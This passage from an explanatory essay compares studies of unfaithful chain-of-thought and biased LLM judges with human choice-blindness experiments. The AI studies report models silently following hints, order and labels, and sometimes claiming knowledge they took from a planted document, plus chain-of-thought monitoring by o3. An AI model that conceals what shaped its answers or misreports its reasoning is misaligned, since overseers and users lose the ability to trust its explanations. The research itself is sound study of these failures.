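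In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. By Young's account, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also tested models that had learned through trial-and-error training to exploit hints for reward, and these models mentioned the hints in under 2 percent of cases.

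Young ran a larger version with 498 questions and 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and a model's size hardly predicted it.

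Young scored the chains of thought in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table shows the acknowledgement rates.

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
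| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor row, nearly all the chains of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. The result therefore depends heavily on which of the two is counted. A model that writes "the professor thinks B, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to B has mentioned the cue without saying that it influenced the answer.

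Comparisons between studies are risky. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost double that of Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, changes to the model since the earlier study, and a broader judging criterion. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the 10,276 switches may have happened by chance.

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on where researchers look. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence internally and systematically suppress it, but the data don't establish this, because a keyword can appear without recognition and a short answer leaves out most of what came before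 it. The lower figure is still the relevant one for the many users who read only the answer.

### Cues that a model finds for itself

In these studies the hint is part of the question, but models that work as agents also pick up information from emails, files and web pages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether that makes a difference in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue is whether the person asking for advice is liberal or conservative. Sometimes a short summary stated the person's leaning, and sometimes the model had to infer it from raw material such as browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as the results of a search through the user's files.

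The researchers counted an acknowledgement only if the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 open-weight models acknowledged the preference less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. When the researchers asked 11 of the models which side the raw material pointed to, each was right more than 80 percent of the time, so the models had not simply failed to understand it.

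An acknowledgement rate takes no account of how often the cue matters in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculate how often a model follows the cue without admitting it:

share of all verdicts that silently follow the cue = share that follow the cue × (1 − acknowledgement rate)

In the engineer's example, order determined about 40 of 200 verdicts, or 20 percent, and the corrected acknowledgement rate was 5 percent. Order therefore determined about 19 percent of all verdicts (0.20 × 0.95) without being acknowledged in the model's explanations.

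The researchers counted an answer as following the cue whenever it took the side the user preferred. With two sides to choose from, a model will sometimes do that by chance. They reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the cue, but they could not eliminate it.

Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between their openness about cues from the user and about cues from a tool for 7 of the 15 models. But for the Qwen 3.5 models, this was mostly because they became less open about cues from the user. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

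### Labels on the texts that a model judges

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, came closer to the bread case. They gave six LLM judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. A line after each pair stated, for example, that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, and the researchers then swapped the labels. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when it had the recent date, and its explanations never mentioned dates. Most of the judges also favoured texts labelled as written by educated, older or human authors, and seldom mentioned those labels. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with GPT-4o and a Gemini model, found no explanations that acknowledged such labels.

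Two judges mentioned the labels more often when explaining their verdicts on factual answers. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46 percent of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57 percent, and both mentioned the author's education even more often. For stories, these rates fell to between 0 and 13 percent, though the labels still swayed both judges. Perhaps a date seems an acceptable reason to trust a factual answer but an odd reason to like a story. That would fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory that explanations follow shared beliefs about what counts as a reason.

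These rates cover all the explanations, not only those for verdicts that changed, so they are not acknowledgement rates in the engineer's sense. The ethnicity results show why this matters. On factual answers, Gemma mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 25 percent of its explanations and Qwen in 46 percent, but the labels produced almost no overall preference. The labels could still have affected individual verdicts, because the researchers measured the net shift. If swapping the labels moved ten verdicts one way and ten the other, the result would be zero.

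The wording of the request is a more serious problem. Marioriyad and colleagues prompted the judges to briefly explain "why this response is better". That is a request for a justification, so a judge that praised the text did what it was asked to do, like Bortolotti's shopper Swati. Nisbett and Wilson also asked their shoppers directly whether position had affected them. Marioriyad and colleagues did not ask the judges this, so their results show that these explanations are useless for detecting bias, but not that the judges would have denied the bias if asked.

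### Five judges and five ways of labelling

Tapwal and colleagues tested five small open-weight judges, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on pairs of document summaries. In most of the experiments, the same LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them a tie. The labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to an older method that extracts sentences from the document. Each judge saw the pairs under five conditions:

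- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** the supposedly correct labels (though where an LLM wrote both summaries, one label was bound to be wrong).
- **Flip:** the same labels, exchanged.
- **Placebo:** a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- **Reveal-After:** exchanged labels at first, then the correct ones.

The researchers also compared three ways of judging. In the baseline, the judge gave its verdict and then a short explanation. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, it first wrote notes on each of those qualities, with supporting quotations. It could not change the notes afterwards, and it had to base its scores and verdict on them alone.

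The procedures differed most clearly when the researchers corrected the exchanged labels. The judges changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts under the baseline procedure and 76 to 82 percent when they considered the four qualities first, but only 5 to 22 percent when they had to commit to their evidence in advance.

This looks like strong support for making judges commit to evidence before they choose, with two caveats. First, a model may change its answer just because it is asked twice, and the researchers do not report what happened when they asked again without correcting the labels. Second, judges that fixed their evidence first called most pairs a tie (82 to 94 percent in the blind condition). That was usually the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that called everything a tie would also never change its verdict, and it would be useless. Tapwal and colleagues report that the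 judges almost always preferred LLM summaries to clearly weaker ones, but not which procedure the judges were following.

The anchoring score is also hard to interpret. The researchers compared each labelled condition with the blind one and divided the shift towards the verdict that the label favoured by the total shift towards any verdict. Under the baseline procedure, the score was 1 with true labels, meaning that all the movement was in the direction of the label, and close to 0 with exchanged labels. The table gives the number of comparisons, out of 1,000, in which each judge preferred summary 1.

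| Judge | No labels | True labels (summary 1 marked as LLM) | Exchanged labels (summary 2 marked as LLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All five judges moved towards summary 1 both times. If they had preferred whichever summary had the LLM label, exchanging the labels would have moved them towards summary 2. A judge that favours the first-listed text whenever it sees labels, whatever the labels are, would produce the same pattern and the same scores. Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order of presentation, which should rule this out if "summary 1" refers to a particular text rather than a position. But then it is unclear why opposite labels would push five judges towards the same text, when the two texts were paraphrases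 by the same author. Either way, the score of 1 is not good evidence that the judges were following the content of the labels.

In a separate check, the researchers gave the judges two copies of the same summary with different labels, and the judges called at least 97 percent of these pairs a tie. So the labels had little effect when the texts were visibly identical. The study also covers only summaries, and the researchers acknowledge that it has no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds.

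They did find that having judges consider the four qualities before deciding can backfire. When they padded one summary with redundant text, these judges shifted towards it more than the baseline judges did. A list of criteria may give a judge more opportunities to reward length while describing it as completeness.

### When only the verdict or only the explanation changes

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that when a model's verdict reverses, its stated reasons often barely change. Eight models answered 200 factual questions, each accompanied by a document that gave a wrong answer. In one condition, the user presented the document as a source after the model had answered. In another, the user told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases involving obscure facts, the same model accepted the document's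 answer under one condition and rejected it under the other.

Jeripity Venkata compared the explanations using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with closely related meanings have a similarity near 1. Explanations for opposite verdicts on the same question had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for explanations of the same verdict and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions. In one example, a document wrongly described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in both answers that he was a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and also taught guitar. It then partly accepted that he was a politician in one answer and rejected it in the other.

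A reader could not have predicted the verdict from those facts. But before comparing the explanations, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which a model would use to report what had swayed it. The comparison shows that the rest of the text barely depends on the verdict, but it can't show that the models concealed the document's influence.

A more direct measure is how often a model followed the document but claimed to know the wrong answer independently. A program flagged this in up to 15.2 percent of the cases in which Llama 4 Maverick followed the document, and in 3.6 to 6.2 percent for the other models. These figures are upper limits because about 40 percent of the flagged cases were false alarms. In one real case, a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, although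 no such village exists.

The models' ratings of their own confidence were somewhat more informative. On obscure facts, models that had known the right answer beforehand gave slightly higher ratings, and models with lower ratings were more likely to follow the document. But prior knowledge explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the ratings.

Tapwal and colleagues looked for the opposite pattern, in which a label changes the explanation but not the verdict. They measured the drift between two explanations as (1 − similarity) ÷ 2, so that identical texts score 0, and reported average drifts of about 0.75 to 0.81. Those drifts imply average similarities of about −0.50 to −0.62. Jeripity Venkata's unrelated explanations, with a similarity of 0.140, would have a drift of only 0.43. Embedding methods differ, but it is hard to believe that two explanations of the same verdict on the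 same summaries were so much further apart than texts about different subjects. The reported figures would be unremarkable as similarities, so the two measures may have been mixed up. Until someone resolves this, the figures are not evidence that the labels made the judges rewrite their explanations.

Szeider provides better evidence that a self-report can change while what it supposedly tracks stays the same. Besides the tool that was described as bringing relief but did nothing, the experiment included a neutral tool that only checked the system's status. Ratings of strain fell by at most 0.57 points after the models used the neutral tool, compared with an average of 1.17 for the relief tool. The soothing description was enough on its own to lower the ratings, which fell by 1.29 points when Szeider kept the description but made the tool's response neutral.

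Szeider then told the models to ignore such language and base their ratings only on their progress. The ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool altogether, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable result. So the earlier lack of such an instruction cannot fully explain why the description affected at least two of the models.

The ratings are a bad guide to progress on the task, since there was none. Szeider suggests that if they tracked an internal state instead, they were like a patient's reports of less pain after taking a sugar pill. The patient's expectations may really have reduced the pain.

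### Whether a simple cue needs a mention

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, though no readable account of a model's computation can be complete. In their study, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models. Their objection to the word "unfaithful" is reasonable, since faithfulness comes in degrees. But someone deciding whether to trust a judge needs to know whether order affected the verdict, and an incomplete explanation can mislead them as badly as a false one.

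METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised a different objection. If a hint just gives the answer, a model can use it without writing out any reasoning, so there is no strong reason to expect the chain of thought to mention it. Harmful plans are likely to be more complicated, so METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests whether models also leave out influences they have to reason about.

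METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note on a code change that gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured difficulty by how confidently each model could work out a clue without writing anything down. It then attached the clues to hard mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers that a model was very unlikely to guess, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

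METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to understand the clue. The model plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them. *Unspoken Hints* found a similar difference between simple and complex hints. Models often used a hint that was just an answer without mentioning it, but they frequently mentioned hints that were written as equations.

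METR's result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a model could pass by showing its steps even if it misdescribed where they came from. In METR's illustration, a model passes if it says it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2 and then carries out the rest of the clue's calculation. When METR counted an explanation as faithful only if the model admitted using the clue, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time.

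For monitoring, the chain of thought may only need to reveal that the model used a clue. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the chains without seeing the clues. o3 correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs in which the model had used a clue and 96.2 percent of those in which it had not. It did almost as well when the clues were simple.

This probably would not work for an LLM judge. A correct answer to a hard mathematics problem looks suspicious without a derivation, so o3 had a sign to look for. But a judge's praise for the short reply's accuracy looks the same whether accuracy or order decided the verdict. A judge can also prefer whichever reply comes first without writing out any reasoning, so METR's findings give no grounds for expecting it to mention that preference.

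## Swapped choices in people

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden avoided Smith and Miller's objection about group differences by secretly swapping each person's choice for the rejected option. The experimenter then knows that each person, on each occasion, is explaining a choice they did not make.

### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, told 120 people that they were studying choice and facial attractiveness. Each person saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a trick from card magic:

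1. The experimenter held up two cards, with a second card hidden behind them that showed the opposite face.
2. Once the participant had pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the cards face down and slid the hidden one across the table, covering the other with a sleeve.
3. The participant picked up the card, which now showed the rejected face, and explained the choice.

The face was out of sight for about two seconds. Participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had left alone.

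The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because it was performed clumsily. People noticed 46 of the remaining 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. The researchers then asked everyone a series of increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped pictures. Counting these later claims, even from people who also picked out some wrong pictures, the total was at most 26 percent of swaps. People noticed more swaps when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but swaps between very different faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones. Before the trick was revealed, 84 percent of those who had missed every swap said that they would notice such a trick.

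Some of the explanations cannot have come from the original choice. One participant had picked a blonde woman, received the dark-haired one, and said "I chose her because she had dark hair". Other explanations fitted only the original choice. A participant holding a picture of a solemn woman claimed to have chosen her because she smiled, but only the woman in the original picture was smiling. So participants sometimes kept their original reason without noticing that it no longer fitted. Many explanations were too general to assign to either face because they cited things everyone has, such as a nose or a personality.

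### How the explanations compare

If people make up their reasons for a swapped face on the spot, one would expect those reasons to be vaguer, more hesitant and less warm than reasons for a real choice. Johansson and colleagues looked for such differences in 228 explanations of real choices and 163 explanations of unnoticed swaps, collected from 80 new participants. Some participants gave short answers, averaging about 20 words. The experimenter encouraged others to keep talking for up to a minute.

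The researchers counted hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, pronouns, word lengths and many other features, including some that other researchers had used to detect lies. They found two differences, both in the longer answers. Nouns made up 8.9 percent of the words about real choices and 7.8 percent of the words about swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7 and 3.7 percent. So many comparisons will produce a few differences of this size by chance. Neither of the two would be statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons, and neither appeared in the explanations from 2005. The same methods could detect differences between groups, since they found more than twenty between men's and women's explanations.

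The 2005 article had raised the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful reports are the ones that need proving. The comparison of wordings doesn't establish this. "She has lovely eyes" may be the real reason for one person's choice and an invention by another, and a word count can't distinguish the two. Deliberate lies are also hard to recognise from wording, and the best software that Johansson and colleagues cite gets only 60 to 65 percent of cases right. But confidence and detail did not help identify confabulated explanations, which suggests that tone is a poor way to spot them.

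### Jam, morals and politics

Strangers' faces are easy to confuse and few people care which one they preferred, so the researchers tried other choices. Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), includes an experiment in a supermarket, where shoppers sampled two jams and two teas and picked a favourite of each. The experimenters secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked the shoppers to sample their favourite again and explain what they liked about it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Most shoppers missed the switch even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

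In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions. People rated their agreement with a list of statements from 1 to 9, then read some of them aloud and explained their ratings. By then the researchers had reversed the meaning of two statements on the form but kept the ratings, so someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the statements were general principles, people caught about a third of the reversals at once and said afterwards that they had noticed another 8 percent. With topical issues they caught nearly half at once. Overall, 69 percent of the participants accepted at least one reversal. Strong opinions helped people notice reversals, but they still missed 31 percent of those in statements they had rated at the very ends of the scale.

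Strandberg (2020) describes similar work on politics in *The malleability of political attitudes*. In one survey, researchers altered people's answers and then misinformed them about which political camp their answers favoured. During the 2016 American presidential election, false feedback led people to express less polarised views of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Researchers have since swapped people's choices in many other settings, including a 2026 experiment on people who label AI answers.

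### Defending an opinion one did not give

Showing people a false answer as their own can also change what they later think. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had 140 people in Sweden mark their agreement with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. One statement proposed that the state take over schools from local authorities. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The software had moved two of them across the midpoint, turning agreement into disagreement or the reverse. Half the participants only read out each answer and said what it meant, while the other half also gave reasons for it. Everyone could correct an answer by pressing a button.

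People corrected 48 percent of the altered answers and accepted the rest. They rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later. In a second experiment with the same procedure, 232 people accepted just under half of the altered answers.

The software chose at random which statements to alter, so the fairest test compares all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones. In both experiments, people's opinions had moved about 12 points further towards the false answer within minutes. After a week the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. Opinions moved much further when people accepted the altered answer than when they corrected it. The table shows the average shift towards the false answer, in points, calculated from Strandberg and colleagues' estimates for the two experiments combined.

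| What the participant did | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Accepted the false answer and only read it out | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Corrected the false answer after being asked for reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Corrected the false answer, with no request for reasons | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Many of these shifts moved people to the other side of the question. In the first experiment, 73 percent of the altered answers that people accepted were past the midpoint minutes later and 41 percent were past it after a week, compared with 11 and 12 percent of unaltered answers.

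Strandberg and colleagues conclude that arguing for a false answer entrenches it. The top two rows seem to support this, but they compare groups that may not be alike. People who had to give reasons corrected more of the false answers, 53 percent against 44 in the first experiment and 56 against 46 in the second, so the ones they still accepted may have concerned questions on which their views were unusually loosely held. Across all the altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the shift, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero in either experiment. People who talked longer about an accepted answer did not shift further, although talking times ranged from half a minute to more than four minutes. However, people's initial confidence in their answers did not predict how far they later shifted, which makes it less likely that loosely held views explain the difference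 between the groups. The evidence that false feedback changes opinions is good, but the claim that reasoning causes much of the change is plausible and less secure.

### Whether silence means ignorance

Calling people blind to their choices assumes that those who did not object did not notice the swap. But someone who notices may stay silent out of politeness, put the swap down to a slip of the finger, or assume it is part of the experiment. The interviews in 2005 gave some evidence that this was rare. When the researchers first asked whether anything had seemed odd, the answers would have added only one swap to those people had noticed at the time.

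Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested the assumption more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), using a computer instead of a card trick. In the first experiment, 41 people saw pairs of colour photographs and chose the one they thought had done better in a photography competition. After a short pause, the screen showed the chosen picture or, in 8 of the 30 rounds, the other one. Participants looked at it for five seconds while a camera measured their pupils, and then explained the choice. In the second experiment, 23 people did much the same with black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

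At the end, the researchers told the participants about the swaps, gave them a sheet with all the pairs, and asked them to mark the swapped ones.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps in total | 328 | 184 |
| Swaps that people reported at once | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Unreported swaps that people identified afterwards | 83.3% (115 of 138) | 29.4% (20 of 68) |
| Reported swaps that people identified afterwards | 86.5% | 52.7% |
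| Unswapped pairs that people marked by mistake | 3.3% | 8.7% |

With the photographs, a person's failure to object was clearly weak evidence that they had missed a swap. Ten people never objected, yet on average they later identified between six and seven of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. One person who never objected during the explanations reacted to the first swaps with surprise ("Huh? I did not choose that") and then calmly gave reasons for the wrong picture.

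The result for faces is harder to read. It looks as if people had noticed only 29 percent of the swaps that they let pass, but they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps that they had complained about aloud. Faces are simply hard to remember. A rough correction treats silently noticed swaps as if they were as memorable as reported ones, and unnoticed swaps as if people marked them no more often than unswapped pairs:

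share silently noticed = (unreported swaps identified − false marks) ÷ (reported swaps identified − false marks)

The formula gives (83.3 − 3.3) ÷ (86.5 − 3.3), or 96 percent, for the photographs and (29.4 − 8.7) ÷ (52.7 − 8.7), or 47 percent, for the faces. The second figure is only a rough guide, and the formula can overstate what people noticed. Someone who missed a swap might look at the sheet, remember liking one picture and explaining the other, and only then work out what must have happened.

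Answers that people gave before they learned about the swaps avoid this problem. When the researchers asked whether anything about the experiment had been special, 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the changed selections, as did 11 of the 20 who answered in the face experiment. After the researchers revealed the swaps, everyone who answered claimed to have noticed them. These later claims deserve less weight, because many people who missed every card swap in 2005 felt sure that they would catch one.

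Both experiments measured people's pupils, which widen at surprise, to find out what people noticed at the time. Pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary outcomes, even after swaps that people did not report at the time. The crucial cases are the swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. The photograph experiment had usable recordings for only 16 of these, from 11 people, and the widening was too small to distinguish from chance. In the face experiment, pupils did widen on such swaps, but the numbers were again small.

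Even a clear result would not settle whether people noticed those swaps and forgot them, or whether their eyes reacted to a mismatch they were never aware of. In an earlier study, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues also found wider pupils after unreported swaps and attributed this to mental effort without awareness of the swap. The Tübingen researchers think this explanation is unlikely because so many of their participants had evidently noticed. Their argument is good for most of the photographs, but weaker for the 48 face swaps, a quarter of the total, that people showed no sign of noticing in anything they said.

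*Restoring sight in choice blindness* concludes that its results suggest "no failure of detection", only a reluctance to report. That conclusion is too strong. The experiments show that people often notice a swap and keep quiet about it, and that earlier studies with only weak checks for this may have overstated the effect. They don't show that people noticed nearly all the swaps in the 2005 study. People can easily blame a wrong picture on a computer fault or a slip of the finger, but a card they have just watched cross the table is harder to doubt. The researchers say that their results may not fully apply to experiments with magic tricks. Some participants in those experiments may have noticed a mismatch but reasonably taken the card as evidence that they had misremembered, and so had no swap to report.

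### When the experimenter seems incompetent

Whether people speak up also depends on whom they would have to contradict. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues gave 77 students a computerised version of the face task, with swaps in rounds 7, 10 and 14. Students explained each choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Nose", and one button read "I chose the other card". After round 8, most students saw a fake Windows error message and went to get help. An actor posing as a researcher then fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. A control group saw no error.

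Before the interruption, the three groups reported between 11 and 15 percent of the swaps. After it, 44 percent of the students who had met the bungling researcher reported the next swap, compared with 11 percent of those who had met the competent one and 13 percent of the control group. By the last swap, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

Two further experiments changed people's expectations before the task began. In one, an actor pretended to be a fellow participant and either praised or criticized the laboratory in the waiting room. None of the students who heard praise reported the first swap, compared with 25 percent of those who heard criticism. In the other, 442 people online read a welcome message that made the researchers sound experienced or inexperienced, and the effect was smaller but in the same direction. In both experiments, the effect faded after the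 first swap.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint sense of error, and that people report the swap only when this sense passes a threshold. Doubts about the experimenter lower the threshold. If that were their only effect, people with such doubts should also report more swaps that never happened. They did in the second and third experiments, but only slightly more.

The first experiment fits the threshold account less well. Students reported an average of about 13 percent of the two swaps after the interruption with the competent researcher, and 37 percent with the incompetent one. The simplest mathematical version of the account assumes that the sense of error follows the same bell curve for real and swapped outcomes, but shifted upwards for swaps. On that assumption, such a rise in correct reports would raise false ones from 1.5 percent to about 8 percent, but the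 actual figure was 2.2 percent. So the students probably didn't just become readier to complain, and may also have begun to check what was on the screen. A rise in reports after a warning sign therefore does not show that people had noticed the earlier swaps and kept silent.

### A mistaken choice or a new one

Philosophers disagree about what people get wrong when they really do miss a swap. On one reading, called choice error, the participant who picked the blonde woman and then praised dark hair still prefers the blonde woman and is mistaken about which face they chose. On the other, called choice change, the participant took the card in their hand to be the chosen one and so came to prefer it. The stated preference is then correct, but the participant hasn't realised that it formed only seconds earlier.

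The lasting shifts in political opinion support choice change, at least for opinions. So does the finding, which Strandberg and colleagues cite from earlier experiments, that people who choose again tend to prefer the option they were falsely told they had chosen. But a later preference doesn't show when the change happened. People might first mistake the swapped option for their own choice, then defend it and come to believe their defence. To tell the two readings apart, an experimenter would have to test people's preference after the swap but before they give any reasons, and even that test might prompt a new choice.

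If the participant is mistaken about the choice, the whole explanation is confabulated, since neither the choice nor the preference behind it exists. If the preference has changed, "I like her dark hair" may be true, and her hair may even be part of what now attracts the participant to her. "I chose her because she had dark hair" is still a confabulation, because dark hair played no part in the original choice. Whether an explanation is confabulated therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter asked why participants *chose* a face or why they *like* it, and on which question participants thought they were answering.

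People who notice the swap and play along are not confabulating. Eight of the ten participants who stayed silent about the swap in the photograph experiment said that they had given reasons for the picture in front of them, much as Bortolotti's shopper Swati did for her stockings. Their explanations might read the same as those of someone who had been completely fooled.

None of these readings shows that people usually invent reasons for choices they did make. The shoppers in the stocking experiment knew which pair they had picked and were wrong only about why, whereas in a swap the experimenter gives people false information about the choice itself. The fluent answers in swap experiments show that people can give convincing reasons for a choice they didn't make, but not how often people invent reasons when nobody interferes.

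### Noticing, objecting and explaining

People who don't object to a swapped choice may have missed the swap, noticed it but stayed polite, or changed their minds, and a count of objections can't distinguish these cases. Experimenters should measure noticing separately, ideally by asking an open question before revealing anything, then giving a memory test that includes unswapped items to show how often people guess. When measuring objections, they should make it as easy to reject an outcome as to accept it. The way people are questioned can greatly affect the results. Marchant and colleagues cite a study in which people detected 33 percent of swaps under the usual procedure but 80 percent when an interviewer first guided them through their memory of choosing.

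Explanations need a separate check against both the chosen face and the rejected one. A reason that fits only the rejected face is good evidence of confabulation if the person has not noticed the swap, and a reason that fits only the chosen face suggests that the person still has some memory of the real choice. Most reasons fit both faces, so they are weak evidence either way.

People's objections can also be misleading. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants got the face they had chosen, but through what appeared to be the wrong movement. They very confidently rejected it. They seem to have been tracking what their hand had done more than which face they preferred.

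## Swapped choices and altered words in language models

People in the face experiment had only their memory to go on when they were handed the wrong card, but a language model usually has a transcript. If the engineer with the two replies about bread tells the model that it chose the long one, the model can catch the mistake by checking its earlier message, which is still in the context. Anyone else who read the transcript could do the same, so the model's objection is weak evidence that it has special knowledge of its own choice.

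Acceptance is also hard to interpret, because a model that accepts the false claim has either overlooked the record or read it and gone along with the user, and neither is much like forgetting a face. To match the human experiment more closely, researchers have hidden a model's earlier answer, forged it, or changed words while the model was still writing.

### People who compare AI answers

Companies pay people to compare pairs of AI answers, and train models on the preferences they collect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether such annotators notice when their choice is swapped. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of answers. After ten of the choices, Wu showed them a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for their reasons. In four of those ten cases, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

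The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote that the answer on the page was not the one they had chosen, so 91 percent went undetected by this measure. But nine of the 39 people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. Wu correctly argues that silent noticing makes no difference to a company collecting preferences, because the wrong preference enters its data either way. It does matter for deciding whose reasons were confabulated.

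Wu also had language models sort the written reasons by which answer they described, and checked the results by hand.

| What the person wrote | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer gave |
| Reasons that fit the answer on the page | 21% | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped answer had |
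| Reasons too vague to place | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Only the third row is good evidence of confabulation. One person in that group had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu reads the second row as implicit detection, but people can keep an old reason without noticing the swap, as did the 2005 participant who cited the missing smile. Two answers to the same question also tend to overlap, so a reason may seem to fit one of them by chance. Sorting the reasons for unswapped choices in the same way would show how often that happens.

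### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu then gave a similar test to fifteen LLM judges, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its verdicts. When a judge had chosen Response B, for example, Wu replied "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. A control condition used the same words with the correct letter.

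Nine of the fifteen models accepted the misattribution at most 1.5 percent of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 percent of the time. So most of these models read their own transcript reliably, but some often did not, or did not act on what they read.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 preferred Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When Wu credited it with choosing A, it gave one of its rare acceptances, praising A as focused and clear and calling B confusing. This resembles a person defending a face they did not choose, but the model's second message also began by choosing A, so it may have been explaining a new verdict rather than the first one.

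To learn how the models caught the false claims, Wu ran another version in which they first answered with only a letter and no reasoning. Acceptance of the false claims rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models caught nearly every false claim with or without their reasoning, and one model showed the opposite pattern. Wu summarizes the result as acceptance surging from near zero to over 50 percent, which describes the typical model poorly.

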